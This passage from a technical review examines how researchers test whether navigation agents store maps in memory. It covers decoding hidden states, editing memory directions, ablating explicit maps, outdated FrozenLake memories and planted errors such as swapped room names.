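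They scored each plan by intersection over union, or IoU. If $P$ is the set of squares that the decoder marks as floor and $T$ is the set that really are floor, then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap T|}{|P \cup T|}$$

The average IoU was 32.5% with the trained agent's memory and 12.5% with the memory of an untrained network that had made the same walks. If a building has 100 squares of floor and the decoder also marks 100, an IoU of 32.5% means it placed about 49 of them correctly, and 12.5% means about 22. The average map decoded from the trained agent's memory was therefore fairly rough, though some were much better. The difference from the untrained network is far too consistent to be chance.

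The agent cannot have sensed some of the detail in the decoded maps. When the agent had walked close to one wall, the decoder often drew a second, parallel wall, as in a corridor, even though the agent had never touched it. Wijmans and colleagues accept that such predictions also need general knowledge of how houses are built, which could lie in the decoder as well as in the agent's network. As with the transplant, a useful control would be a plain list of the positions the agent had visited, with each collision marked.

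### Positions the agent has left

Another set of decoders tried to recover where the agent had been $k$ steps earlier, for values of $k$ up to 256. Wijmans and colleagues measured the error relative to how far the agent had moved since then:

$$\text{relative error} = \frac{\lVert \hat{s}_{t-k} - s_{t-k} \rVert}{\lVert s_{t-k} - s_t \rVert}$$

Here $s_t$ is the agent's current position, $s_{t-k}$ is its true earlier position and $\hat{s}_{t-k}$ is the decoder's estimate. For positions 100 steps back, the estimates were off by 1.0 metre on average, a relative error of 0.55. Baseline decoders trained on hidden states from unrelated trips were off by 3.2 metres, a relative error of 1.0. The agent's memory therefore holds information about where it has been.

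The decoders make larger errors on loops. Wijmans and colleagues conclude from this that the agent's map depends on the task, since only the features that help it reach the goal are worth keeping.

The measure could produce part of this effect by itself, because it divides the error by the agent's distance from its earlier position, and a loop makes that distance small. If the agent has walked 8 metres down a hall, a 1-metre error in its earlier position gives a relative error of 0.125. If it has spent the same time going into an alcove and coming out, and is now 2 metres from the earlier position, the same error gives 0.5. Comparing absolute errors for positions at equal distances would remove this problem. The decoder may also contribute to the effect, because most of its training examples show an agent making progress. When the memory is vague, it will tend to predict steady forward movement,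 which is wrong on a loop.

In a further experiment, Wijmans and colleagues trained decoders to predict the agent's future positions. The decoders made large, systematic errors when the agent was about to turn back, which is a sign of the second problem. Forgetting cannot explain these errors, because the agent had not yet walked that part of its path.

An agent that has planned a route around several obstacles might hold that route in its memory, and a decoder could then recover it before the agent moved. For the blind agent, the decoders beat the baseline ten steps ahead, but over longer spans they were no better than the baseline in absolute error and worse in relative error. This is weak evidence against planning, because the agent was in an unfamiliar building and could not plan around walls it had not yet found. Wijmans and colleagues point out that an agent would not take a path if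 it knew the path would force it to turn back. The same test would be more informative on a return trip through rooms the agent had already crossed.

### Agents with a depth camera

Wijmans and colleagues also looked for floor plans in the memory of an agent with a depth camera, and the result was mixed. They report IoU and balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of floor squares and the share of blocked squares that the decoder gets right. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%.

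| Source of the memory | IoU (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained depth-camera agent | 40.1 | 61.8 |
| Untrained network | 42.9 | 53.1 |

The order of the two IoU figures in the original text is ambiguous, so the table follows the text's statement that the untrained network scored higher.

The two measures can rank decoders differently because a decoder can get a fairly high IoU just by marking many squares as floor. Suppose a plan has 100 squares, 40 of them floor. A decoder that marks every square as floor has an IoU of 40% and a balanced accuracy of 50%. Another decoder marks 20 of the floor squares correctly and wrongly marks 15 of the 60 blocked squares as floor. Its plan is more informative, but its IoU is only 36%, while its balanced accuracy is 62.5%. Balanced accuracy therefore suggests that the trained depth-camera agent's memory held some information about the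 layout, since its score of 61.8% is well above the 50% expected from guessing, while the untrained network's 53.1% is close to it.

This also affects the result for the blind agent, which Wijmans and colleagues report only as IoU. An almost uninformative memory scored 42.9% in the depth-camera test, while the untrained memory in the blind agent's test scored 12.5%. The two tests used different buildings, but the contrast shows that IoU can be low because the decoder marks little floor, not only because the memory contains little information. Balanced accuracy would better show how much training added to the blind agent's memory.

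Wijmans and colleagues conjecture that learning produces a map only when the task has no trivial solution, which would explain why a map is harder to find in an agent with more senses. An agent that can see an open doorway can steer through it without remembering the room behind, so training doesn't have to produce a map. A blind agent can't navigate this way. They also suggest that a sighted agent might keep a sparser record, such as a graph of which places connect, and use its camera to get the details when it arrives. A decoder that looks for walls would miss such a graph.

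Both ideas predict the same poor floor plans, so the depth-camera result does not favour either. A tester could try to distinguish them by decoding connections between rooms instead of squares of floor. To test the conjecture about trivial solutions, the tester could train several agents with different camera ranges, say half a metre, 2 metres and 10 metres, and check whether the decoded maps get worse as the range increases. Comparing the blind agent with the depth-camera agent is less conclusive, because the two also trained on different sets of buildings.

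### Better decoding with worse navigation

An accurate decoder does not show that the agent uses the information it decodes. Mirowski and colleagues trained a linear decoder to identify each agent's position among 77 locations in an I-shaped maze. The decoder was most accurate for the agent with a plain recurrent memory, but that agent was not the best navigator.

| Agent in the I-shaped maze | Position decoded (%) | First trip to goal (s) | Repeat trips (s) | Mean score |
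|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 42.2 | 9.3 | 9.0 | 102 |
| Plain recurrent memory | 87.8 | 15.3 | 3.2 | 203 |
| Two-layer memory, trained to predict depth and revisits | 68.5 | 10.7 | 2.7 | 252 |
| Two-layer memory, trained to predict depth from memory | 62.3 | 8.8 | 2.5 | 269 |
| Two-layer memory, trained on all of these predictions | 61.0 | 9.9 | 2.5 | 251 |

The agent whose position was decoded with 68.5% accuracy returned to the goal faster and scored higher than the plain agent, whose position was decoded with 87.8% accuracy. Its design also scored higher when Mirowski and colleagues averaged the scores of the five best agents of each design (266 against 244). Among the agents with memory, the two whose positions were hardest to decode returned to the goal even faster.

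Mirowski and colleagues explain this by the maze's symmetry. The way into one arm takes the same moves as the way into the arm diagonally opposite, for example straight on and then left twice. An agent can therefore use one routine for both arms and doesn't need to distinguish them at every step. When the researchers plotted the hidden states, the plain agent's formed four separate clusters, one for each goal location. Those of the agent with 68.5% decoding accuracy formed two main clusters, with opposite arms close together.

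The missing information may also have been elsewhere in the network. The decoder read only the last memory layer, but the more elaborate agents had two. Mirowski and colleagues suggest that the other layer supplied information about which goal was current. Finding little information in one layer therefore doesn't show that the whole agent lacks it.

Successful decoding also does not prove that an agent remembers anything. In a small maze with a fixed goal, the decoder recovered the memoryless agent's position 64.3% of the time. That agent's network uses only the current camera image, which often shows enough of the walls to identify the place.

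Over all their mazes, Mirowski and colleagues saw a link between decoding accuracy and score. In the small maze where the goal moved between episodes, for instance, the agent whose position could be decoded most accurately (85.5%) also scored highest. But in the larger maze with a moving goal, an agent whose position was decoded with 51.0% accuracy found the goal in 90 of 100 episodes, while one at 81.5% found it in only 74. Decoding accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent relies on its position, which only editing its memory can establish. These figures don't show that a less accurate sense of position helps, because the agents also differed in their inputs and training.

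### Aligning memory with the shape of a path

Jin and Jia did both the decoding and the editing on the agent that learned to take near-optimal paths through unfamiliar 10×10 mazes. They looked for the parts of its 128-number hidden state that vary with the path the agent takes, rather than decoding a floor plan.

To compare paths of different lengths, they turned each one into a picture of 21 by 21 pixels. Pixels on the path are bright, and brightness falls off steadily with distance. If $d_i$ is the distance from a pixel to the $i$-th point on the path, the pixel's brightness is

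$$\max_i\ \max(0,\ \alpha - \beta\, d_i)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the peak brightness and how fast it fades. Similar paths give similar pictures.

They then used canonical correlation analysis, a statistical method that finds what two sets of measurements have in common. In this case one set is the hidden state $h$ and the other is the picture $y$, recorded for thousands of paths. The method looks for a weighted sum of the memory numbers and a weighted sum of the pixels that rise and fall together as closely as possible:

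$$\rho_1 = \max_{a,\,b}\ \text{corr}(a \cdot h,\ b \cdot y)$$

For example, $b$ might give positive weights to pixels on the right of the picture and negative weights to those on the left, so that $b \cdot y$ is large for paths that lead east. The weights $a$ would then give the combination of memory numbers that correlates best with how far east the path leads. The method then looks for the next most correlated pair that is unrelated to the first, and so on. Each set of weights $a$ defines a direction in the space of possible hidden states, and the directions with the highest correlations are the ones "aligned" with the paths.

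The first ten pairs all had correlations above 0.8. Any network that produces the right actions might show some alignment, so Jin and Jia also tested an artificial control whose hidden states were random except that they led to the correct actions. Its correlation was high for only about the first three pairs and then fell quickly. The trained network therefore stores more information about its path than just the next move.

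The ten strong correlations may reflect fewer than ten separate facts about space, however. Suppose a memory and a picture both depend only on the direction of the goal. If both contain the sine and cosine of that angle and of twice that angle, the analysis can find four perfect correlations from this one fact. The direction and distance of the goal might account for a good part of the alignment, since these two quantities produced the clearest patterns when Jin and Jia coloured their plots of the hidden states.

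A more important limit is that the pictures show only the path through the maze, so two mazes with the same best path but different side corridors would have identical pictures. The analysis finds the parts of memory that vary with where the agent goes, but is not designed to find what the agent remembers about places it avoids.

### Randomising the aligned directions

Jin and Jia next tested whether the aligned directions affect behaviour. In a new maze, their agent usually needs about 250 steps to explore and settle on a stable route. When they started the agent with the hidden state of one that had already settled, the typical time to a stable route fell to about 50 steps. That leaves little time for searching, since even a trip between opposite corners of an empty 10×10 grid takes 18 moves.

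Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, set out the editing procedure step by step. They convert the settled state $h^*$ into coordinates $z$ along the directions from the correlation analysis, replace some of the coordinates with random noise to get $\tilde{z}$, and convert back:

$$z = A\,h^*, \qquad \tilde{h} = A^{\dagger}\,\tilde{z}$$

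Here $A$ holds the weights that define the directions, and $A^{\dagger}$ reverses the conversion. The agent starts its episode with $\tilde{h}$ as its memory. The table gives the peak of the distribution of times in each condition.

| Memory at the start | Typical steps to a stable route |
|---|---|
| Empty | about 250 |
| Settled state, unaltered | about 50 |
| Settled state, aligned directions kept and the rest randomised | about 50 |
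| Settled state, aligned directions randomised and the rest kept | about 250 |

The last two rows make this result much more specific than a drop in performance after erasure. Jin and Jia typically chose the top five to ten of 128 directions, so the harmful edit disturbed less than 10% of the directions and the harmless one over 90%. The harm therefore came from what those few directions carried, not simply from disturbing a large part of the memory.

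In their introduction, Jin and Jia make the stronger claim that disturbing the most aligned directions doubles path length and halves the success rate. Their results section shows no measurements of either effect, so the distributions of times it does show are better evidence. Doubling the path length would mean that the edit made the agent worse than normal, but the distributions show that the agent lost the benefit of the implanted state and took about as long as one starting with nothing.

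The two papers probably describe the same experiment, although neither says so. They share a first author, whose given name and surname appear in opposite orders, and their mazes, type of network, conditions and typical times all match, so the 2026 figures should not count as an independent replication. Li and colleagues extend the correlation analysis to a video game, other kinds of network and another training method, and again find ten correlations above 0.7, but they report the injection test only for the maze agent.

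Li and colleagues conclude that the unaligned directions are causally irrelevant to the task, but another of their experiments suggests a different reason why randomising those directions did no harm. When they added noise to the hidden states of settled agents, the states usually drifted back to the same repeating pattern. So the network may use the unaligned directions but repair them within a few steps. If an edit to a recurrent memory has no effect, the tester should run the decoder again several steps later to check whether the edit has faded and, if it has, reapply it at every step.

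### A solved route or a map

The injected state may carry a solved route instead of a map. It comes from an agent that had already found a good path and was repeating it, and Li and colleagues describe it as encoding the solution. An agent given only a list of moves, such as "right, right, down, right", would also settle in about 50 steps.

Jin and Jia's method of obtaining settled states makes this more likely. In a procedure they call cyclic stimulation, they disconnect the network from the maze and repeatedly feed it the observations from one good path, starting from random hidden states. They keep the states that lead to the same actions as the original path. A diagram in their paper presents this as a way to find the states to inject. Such a state has received information only from the path and the squares right beside it, so if injecting it gives the full benefit, a map of the rest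 of the maze isn't needed for that benefit.

An agent that explores the maze normally might keep more, but repeating a route tends to wear away older memories. Li and colleagues prove this for a network whose updates always draw nearby states together. If two copies of such a network begin with different memories, $h_0$ and $h'_0$, and then receive the same inputs, the difference between them shrinks:

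$$\lVert h_t - h'_t \rVert \le \lambda^t\, \lVert h_0 - h'_0 \rVert, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

One copy might have explored a side corridor that the other never entered. After enough identical trips along the main route, their memories would be almost the same, and neither could hold any detail about the corridor.

The proof holds only within a region of states where the network behaves in this way, and a network can have many such regions. When Li and colleagues started the network from 100,000 random states and fed it the same observations each time, it settled into many different repeating patterns. Early exploration could therefore have a lasting effect by determining which pattern the memory settles into. That might be enough to store a choice between routes, but it is a less natural way to store a floor plan.

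Moving the goal after the injection would help show whether the injected memory holds a map or only a route. Jin, Jia, Li and colleagues do not report such a test. Their agent sees only the nine squares around it and doesn't receive the goal's coordinates, so it would probably walk to the old goal first in either case. From there, an agent with a map of what it had explored could skip the dead ends and search the remaining squares. It should find the new goal sooner than an agent that began at the old goal with an empty memory, whereas a stored route alone should give little or no advantage. For this test, the injected state should come from an agent that explored the maze widely.

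Moving the start would give a result that is easier to interpret. An agent with a map could go directly from the new start to the remembered goal, while an agent with a stored route would have to wander until it reached a part of the maze it recognised. But in training, the program always returned the agent to the same start and never moved the goal within a maze, so the agent might fail either test only because the situation was unfamiliar. An agent trained for PointGoal navigation would be a better subject because it receives the goal's coordinates at every step, and a tester can change them directly.

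A tester could also look for the map by repeating the correlation analysis with pictures of the maze in place of pictures of the path. The comparison should use groups of mazes that have the same best path but different side corridors. Any part of memory that varies with the side corridors holds information that a stored route would not need. The tester could then choose a blocked corridor that would shorten the route if it were open, and edit that part of memory to represent the corridor as open. An agent that plans should turn into the corridor, while one that follows a stored route should walk past it.

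### What training on routes or random walks produces

Whether a network stores routes or a map may depend on what its training required. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) compares GPT-2 models, which are small language models, trained in different ways on text describing movements on a grid. One, called the Foraging model, learned to predict the steps of random walks. Another learned to produce shortest paths, using data built on Hamiltonian paths, which visit every square of a grid exactly once. A third began as a shortest-path model and was trained further on exploratory data.

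The Foraging model, a language model that processes text in a series of layers, developed a map-like code. Interventions showed that in the early layers the model depended on the words for past directions, such as the record of each step it had taken. By the middle layers it had combined the steps into something like coordinates and no longer needed those words. With a short history the model relied on a simpler rule, and it switched to the map-like code when the history was longer. A tester who tried only short sequences could therefore have missed the code's role.

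The shortest-path models depended on the direction words in every layer. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* describes their method as path-dependent, meaning that they worked from the sequence of moves without converting it into a position independent of the path. Further training on exploratory data helped the third model handle new cases, but it kept the same method. Better generalisation therefore does not prove that a model has switched from routes to a map.

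These results seem to conflict with two claims about navigation agents. Jin and Jia argue that durable spatial knowledge comes from acting in the world and that passive observation is usually not enough, yet the Foraging model learned its map-like code just by predicting recorded walks. Wijmans and colleagues argue that learning to reach goals is enough to produce a map, but here the models trained on goals were the ones that lacked a map. The settings are very different, which may explain both conflicts. The shortest-path models learned from finished solutions and never had to discover a wall, while Wijmans and colleagues' blind agent had to find its own way through unknown buildings and remember what had gone wrong.

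The comparison also distinguishes having a map from choosing a route. The Foraging model was not trained to find the best route to a goal, so its coordinates may not be connected to any process that compares routes. The models that did produce shortest paths did so without such coordinates. Editing the Foraging model's coordinates could show that it uses them to predict the next step of a walk. To test whether it also plans with them, researchers would need to give it a goal and check whether the same edit changes its route.

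## Removing, ageing and falsifying explicit maps

Many recent navigation agents rely on a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text and produces text. These agents record what they learn about a building in an explicit map, which may be a grid, a graph or written notes. The entries in the map have a known meaning, unlike the numbers in a hidden state, so a tester can delete an entry, let it go out of date or replace it with a false one, and know exactly what has changed.

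### How these agents store places and choose a target

*What Should a Navigator Remember?* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that follows written directions through unfamiliar buildings. One model describes the camera images in words, and another, called the reasoner, decides where to go. The agent's memory has three parts. Task memory holds the directions, divided into steps, and a marker for the current step. Temporal memory holds the last eight images and summaries of everything earlier. The agent summarises each batch of eight images in a short text, condenses every five of these texts into one, and links each text to the stretch of path it covers. Spatial memory holds an occupancy grid (a floor plan in which each square is free, occupied or unknown), the path so far and the current target.

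The reasoner either picks a waypoint or has the agent turn on the spot to look around. If it picks a waypoint, an ordinary program plans a path there around the obstacles on the grid and issues the individual steps. The agent keeps the waypoint until it reaches or passes it, gets stuck or runs out of allotted steps.

A graph can serve the same purpose with less detail. *MG-Nav* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) builds one from a recorded tour of a building. It picks well-spaced positions from the tour as nodes, stores the appearance of a few views and objects at each, and links nodes that followed one another on the tour. Given a photograph as its goal, the agent finds the node that best matches the photograph and the node that best matches its current view, then uses A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm, to find a route between them. The search can combine parts of the tour in a new order,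 but it cannot use a doorway that the tour never went through.

In both systems, a search program plans over the stored layout, so deleting a link or blocking a square would change its route. It is less clear how the learned model uses the memory. Peng and colleagues' reasoner might choose a waypoint from the map, from the current image, or from general knowledge, such as the fact that refrigerators are usually in kitchens.

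### Taking parts of the memory away

Peng and colleagues removed parts of their agent and measured how well it then followed a standard set of written directions. In the table, the goal area is the region where stopping counts as success.

| Version | SR (%) | SPL | SPL ÷ SR | Entered the goal area at some point (%) | Average path (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete agent | 26.3 | 19.6 | 0.75 | 32.8 | 16.9 |
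| No spatial map | 20.5 | 14.2 | 0.69 | 34.5 | 18.6 |
| No temporal memory | 19.0 | 11.2 | 0.59 | 47.5 | 39.1 |
| Neither | 18.5 | 13.9 | 0.75 | 49.2 | 31.7 |
| No looking around | 19.0 | 15.1 | 0.79 | 29.5 | 16.7 |

Removing the map lowered SR by 5.8 points and SPL by 5.4. If efficiency on successful trips had stayed at 0.75, the lower SR alone would have reduced SPL by 4.3 points, so only about 1 point of the SPL drop came from longer routes. Removing temporal memory lowered SR by 7.3 points and SPL by 8.4, and about 3 points of that SPL drop came from longer routes.

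Even these small losses of efficiency are uncertain. In another experiment, the complete agent had an SR of 27.0% and an SPL of 15.5 on 200 selected episodes, an SPL-to-SR ratio of only 0.57. The choice of episodes can therefore change the ratio as much as any of the removals did, and each version of the agent succeeded on a different set of episodes.

The agent without temporal memory entered the goal area more often than the complete agent, but it stopped there in only 40% of those episodes, compared with 80% for the complete agent. It seems to have kept walking because it could not track which directions it had already followed. The drop is serious, but it has little to do with choosing a route.

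Removing the map also removed the path planner, which had nothing left to search. The agent then walked straight towards each waypoint and could run into furniture that the planner would have avoided. The drop in success rate could therefore come entirely from worse steering, even if the reasoner had never used the map. To separate the reasoner's use of the map from the planner's, a tester could hide the map from one at a time.

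When the agent lost both its map and its temporal memory, it had a higher SPL and shorter paths than when it lost temporal memory alone. This is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the map improves the agent's routes, but it may be chance, since Peng and colleagues give no margins of error. The agent lost as many successes without the ability to look around as it did without temporal memory, so a loss of this size is not specific to memory.

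Adding a memory to a different agent avoids some of these problems. Peng and colleagues added their temporal memory to CA-Nav, which uses a language model only to divide the directions into steps. CA-Nav's SR rose slightly, from 24.3% to 24.7%, while its SPL rose from 9.7 to 12.6 and its average path fell from 27.8 to 23.5 metres. Because the success rate barely changed, this is better evidence that a record of past observations shortens the agent's paths.

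### A map without a position

*SuperNav-1.5* tests the effect of removing each part of an inherited memory separately. Its agent searches for objects using an occupancy grid and a set of place records from an earlier visit. Each record has a name, a description, some facts and a position. The agent started from a different place than on the first visit. With nothing removed, it found the object in 82.5% of tasks, with an SPL of 53.3. Without the place records, its success rate fell to 77.5% and its SPL to 46.3. Without the grid, they fell to 70.0% and 35.6.

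When the agent kept the grid and the records but had no help finding its position on the old map, SR still fell to 72.5% and SPL to 36.2, almost as low as without the grid. Performance can therefore drop even when the agent has lost none of its knowledge of the building, because it may not know where it is on the map.

These figures come from only 40 tasks, and the grid's apparent benefit is just five more successes, 33 against 28. Removing the grid also disabled the tool that drives the robot to known places. In a larger test in *SuperNav-1.5*, with 150 tasks, an agent that inherited the whole memory from the earlier visit had an SPL of 50.2, against 43.6 for one that inherited nothing. Losing the entire inherited memory therefore lowered SPL by about 7 points, while removing just the grid lowered it by almost 18. Most of the larger drop probably came from the missing tool, since an agent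 with no inherited memory can still build a new map and navigate with it.

### Clearing the map between tasks

In *NavHarness*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) left the agent's tools working and removed only what it carried over from earlier tasks. The agent makes a series of searches in one house, each starting where the last one ended. It builds an occupancy grid of each floor, saves photographs of named places, and records each search, including where it looked, what it ruled out and what it left unfinished. The language model starts a new conversation for every search, so it gets information about earlier searches only from these files.

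Even when its map was cleared after each task, the agent built a new one and planned on it during the next task. Zhao and colleagues ran each condition on 2,669 searches with Anthropic's Opus 5 and repeated it with three random seeds. The table gives SR, with SPL in brackets.

| | Earlier records kept | Earlier records hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier map kept | 81.5% (55.0) | 71.8% (41.8) |
| Earlier map cleared | 68.9% (39.8) | 66.8% (37.4) |

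Clearing the map lowered SR by 12.6 points, with a 95% interval of 9.7 to 15.6, and increased the number of steps by 32%. Hiding the records lowered SR by 9.7 points and increased the number of steps by 25%. These tests provide much stronger evidence than the other removals because they were large and the agent could still steer around obstacles.

Compared with an agent that carried over nothing, the map alone added 5.0 points and the records alone added 2.1, but together they added 14.7. The agent may need both, because a record that the dresser is in the back bedroom is of limited use without a route to that room, and a map of free and occupied squares doesn't show which room has the dresser. But the records may also refer to saved places that disappear when the tester clears the map, so they could be less useful alone than records written to work without a map.

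Even a clean removal of the map can change more than what the agent knows. *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* (La Malfa, Alon and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on a simulated evacuation, in which the agent explores a building and then names the safest room for people to gather in. In one condition, a program kept the agent's map as a list of rooms, doorways and objects. In the other, the model had no stored map and had to rely on the full record of its past images and answers. All ten models that ran in both conditions reported less of what they had seen when they had no stored map. Of the objects they had seen, the seven models with public weights listed 29% in the correct room without the stored map and 56% with it.

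Two newer commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, explored more of the building without the stored map. With it, each stopped early in 74% of episodes, leaving rooms unvisited, compared with 21% and 10% without it. The two conditions also differed in how much history the models could see, because an agent with the stored map received only its last three steps. A tester who looked only at coverage might conclude that the map was harmful.

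### The same knowledge in another format

When Peng and colleagues removed temporal memory, they gave the reasoner the eight most recent images instead of written summaries, so their test changed both the format and the content of the memory. Format alone can matter because a language model may fail to use information that is present but awkwardly arranged.

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied the format directly in *Thinking on Maps*. They turned small areas of 15 cities into grids of 20 by 20 squares containing roads, intersections and places of interest. An agent explored each grid while seeing only its immediate surroundings, then answered questions about directions, distances and routes. The language model had to work out the routes from its memory, without a separate search program.

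How the agent explored had little effect on the accuracy of its answers, but it planned substantially better routes when its memory was arranged as a sequence or a graph than when it was less structured. Wei and colleagues also report that newer and larger models stopped improving on these questions beyond a certain level of ability. An agent may therefore fail to plan a route because its memory is hard to use, even if that memory contains every road the route needs.

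An agent's benefiting from a sequence of places is not clear evidence that it uses a map, because such a sequence is close to a route memory. To distinguish a map from a route memory, a tester would have to ask for routes that the agent had not walked. These routes are easier to find in a graph, which groups each intersection's connections together, than in a sequence, where they may be scattered over several visits.

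Zhao and colleagues found a comparable effect during navigation. When a search stalls, their agent writes a note and continues the search in a new conversation. The note distinguishes places the agent has only visited from places where it has evidence that the object is absent, and lists untried options. Replacing it with an ordinary summary of the same length cut SR from 81.5% to 73.2%, about the same as an empty note (72.9%). The summary may have left out facts as well as arranging them differently, so the result does not isolate the effect of format. It does show that the amount of stored text is a poor measure of how much an agent remembers.

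### Letting the map go out of date

A map that was accurate last week may be wrong today because someone has locked a door or moved a cabinet. Giving an agent an old map is a more specific test than removing the map, because the tester knows which entries have become false. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Memory Lies*, ran this test in a simple game called FrozenLake. The agent starts in one corner of an 8×8 grid and has 50 moves to reach the opposite corner. About a quarter of the squares are holes, and stepping into one ends the episode and counts as a death.

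The agent's memory has 64 lines, each labelling one square as safe ice or a dangerous hole. After writing this memory, the program turns some ice into holes and some holes into ice, always leaving a way through. It changes scattered squares in one version, clusters of squares in another, and squares in a third while the agent is moving. Clustered changes made an average of 14% of the lines false, or about nine of the 64.

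The agent also received the true, current grid at every step, so its memory added no useful information, and the false entries contradicted the grid. Sun and Zhang tested four language models with the grid presented as text. In the filtered condition, the model first checked its memory against the grid, ten entries at a time, and deleted any it judged false. The table lists the success rate and then the death rate for clustered changes.

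| Model | Raw memory | Filtered memory | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.4% / 74.4% | 32.8% / 31.6% | 28.8% / 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.4% / 49.6% | 49.6% / 31.2% | 53.6% / 30.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 74.8% / 21.6% | 83.2% / 10.0% | 83.2% / 1.6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 80.0% / 12.0% | 82.0% / 10.0% | 80.0% / 8.0% |

GPT-4o died more than twice as often with the old memory as with no memory. Much of this harm came from the false entries, not just the extra text. When Sun and Zhang used the correct answers to remove all the false entries and keep the other 55 or so, GPT-4o's success rate rose by 18 to 24 points with clustered or ongoing changes. The model's own filter did about as well. Checking all 64 entries at once was much less effective, and GPT-4o still died in 66.0% of episodes.

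Having no memory hurt performance much less. GPT-4o's success rate was 4 points lower with no memory than with a filtered one, mainly because it ran out of moves in 43% of episodes instead of 36%. The other three models did about as well or better without memory. The whole grid was visible, so this result is expected and does not show that a robot could do without a map in a building where walls hide most of the layout.

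GPT-4o is also much older than the other models, and the effect was small for Qwen3.6-Plus. All of Qwen's rates are multiples of 2%, as they would be if each of the 50 grids gave the same result in all five attempts. If so, its death rates of 12% and 8% represent only six and four grids. GLM-5.1's success rates with either kind of filter and with no memory were identical in all three versions of the test, which is unlikely for separate runs, so its figures deserve less weight.

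### When the agent cannot see the change

Sun and Zhang also asked six models to pick out the false entries, showing the current grid either as text or as a picture. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of false entries that a model flags with the share of its flagged entries that are false. With text, four models scored above 0.88 and two small ones scored about 0.2 and 0.3. With pictures of the same grids, Qwen3.6-Plus still scored 0.887, but GPT-4o's score fell by about 0.6 and GLM-5.1's fell to 0.067. From pictures, GLM-5.1 flagged 4.5% of the "safe" squares that had become holes and 5.0% of those that were still safe. It apparently repeated its memory and said that the picture matched it.

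In a small navigation test with pictures, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.1 succeeded more often with a raw, outdated memory than without one in eight of nine comparisons. With scattered changes, for example, GLM-5.1 reached the goal in 23% of episodes with the old memory and in none without it. Each figure comes from only 30 episodes, but the result has a plausible explanation. Around 90% of the entries were still true, and these models read the picture so poorly that the entries may have been their best information. Relying on an old map may therefore be reasonable, and a tester should check whether an agent can perceive a change before treating its trust in the map as an error.

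An agent may also cope with an outdated map because another part of the system handles the changes. Wang and colleagues report only minor drops in performance when they added obstacles after building their graph. The graph supplies widely spaced waypoints, and a separate network uses the camera to steer between them. That network can go around a new chair without any change to the graph. This makes the robot more reliable, but it also makes the small drops in performance weak evidence of how the robot uses its graph.

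### Where the false entries led

If an agent uses an old map, it should fail where the map is wrong. Sun and Zhang describe one grid on which GPT-4o walked into a hole at square (5,4) on its ninth move. Its memory listed that square as safe. After the filter deleted the entry, the agent took the same first eight moves, went around the hole and reached the goal in 26 moves. With no memory, it ran out of moves before reaching the goal.

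That example fits the prediction well, but the averages are weaker evidence. Sun and Zhang report that GPT-4o's fatal runs with the raw memory averaged only 8.5 moves, compared with 14.5 for its successful runs, and they take this as a sign that the memory led it straight into holes. But the goal is at least 14 moves away, so an agent that takes nearly the shortest path and dies on the way will usually have a shorter run than one that arrives. The comparison with fatal runs without memory, which averaged 12.7 moves, is more useful. Comparing the number of deaths on squares falsely labelled "safe" in the memory with the number in correctly labelled holes would be better than either.

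Even a perfect match between deaths and false labels would not show planning. An agent could check only the map entry for the next square and step forward if the square is labelled "safe". Such an agent would fall into the new holes without comparing routes.

### Planting an error

A tester can plant an error whose effects are easy to recognise, rather than rely on whichever errors appear as a map ages. Suppose a robot's notes list eight places in an office, including a printer and a water dispenser. The tester swaps their stored positions and asks the robot to find the printer. A robot that uses its notes should go to the dispenser first, while one that ignores them and searches at random would do so about one time in eight. If the robot goes to the dispenser first in nine of ten trials, the probability of this happening by chance is less than one in ten million.

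Ten trials with a planted error can provide better evidence of whether an agent uses its notes than the 40 tasks in *SuperNav-1.5*, where a difference of five successes had several possible causes. This is because a planted error should lead an agent that uses its notes to make one particular mistake, while removing the notes should only lower its score. Swapping entries also keeps their number, length and format the same, which avoids the unfamiliar inputs that complicate the erasure of hidden states. The tester should run the same trials with the correct notes to check that the agent doesn't pass the dispenser on its way to the printer anyway.

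Zhao and colleagues came close to this test. When their agent's search stalled, they gave it a note from a different task. The agent found the object in 68.5% of tasks with the wrong note, compared with 72.9% with an empty one. The wrong note apparently hurt performance, so the agent must have acted on what it read. However, the researchers replaced the whole note at once, and a lower average does not show where the agent went. A stronger test would be whether the agent skipped the rooms that the wrong note had ruled out.

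Their agent also makes its own errors. To try to catch these, a separate model checks each completed search before the result enters the records. With this check, 90.7% of the recorded outcomes were correct, compared with 82.6% when the system accepted every claim. The check does not change the search it evaluates, but without it, SR on later tasks fell by 2.5 points (95% interval 0.6 to 4.5) and SPL fell from 55.0 to 48.2. In one example, an incomplete note led the agent to the wrong mirror, and the agent recovered by going back to an older, more detailed record that mentioned an unchecked wall.

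### Swapping the names of rooms

La Malfa and colleagues planted an error in an otherwise unchanged map to find out why their agents chose a particular room. An agent could make a good choice for an evacuation based on what it had found while exploring, such as a stove in one room and open floor in another, or based on the rooms' names, since kitchens are usually more hazardous than living rooms.

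The agents' choices were somewhat better than chance. La Malfa and colleagues judged rooms by their hazards, whether they were corridors, how many doorways people had to cross to reach them, and their size. They counted a choice as sound if no other room the agent had entered was at least as good on all four criteria and better on one. With the stored map, models with public weights made a sound choice in 75% of episodes, compared with 66% if they had chosen at random among the rooms they had entered. The three commercial models did so in 64% of episodes, compared with 49% for random choice.

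For the intervention, La Malfa and colleagues swapped the name of the room each model had chosen with the name of a room of another type, then asked the model the final question again. They made the swap in the stored list and in the model's recent reasoning, but left the objects, doorways and image unchanged. A model that had chosen mainly by name should now pick the other room.

After the swap, models with public weights switched to that room in 33% of cases and commercial models in 22%. When La Malfa and colleagues repeated the original question unchanged, the rates were only 9% and 5%. The swap had a significant effect on seven of the eleven models. The effect was largest for Qwen3-VL 235B, at 39 percentage points, and only Gemini 4 Argon showed none.

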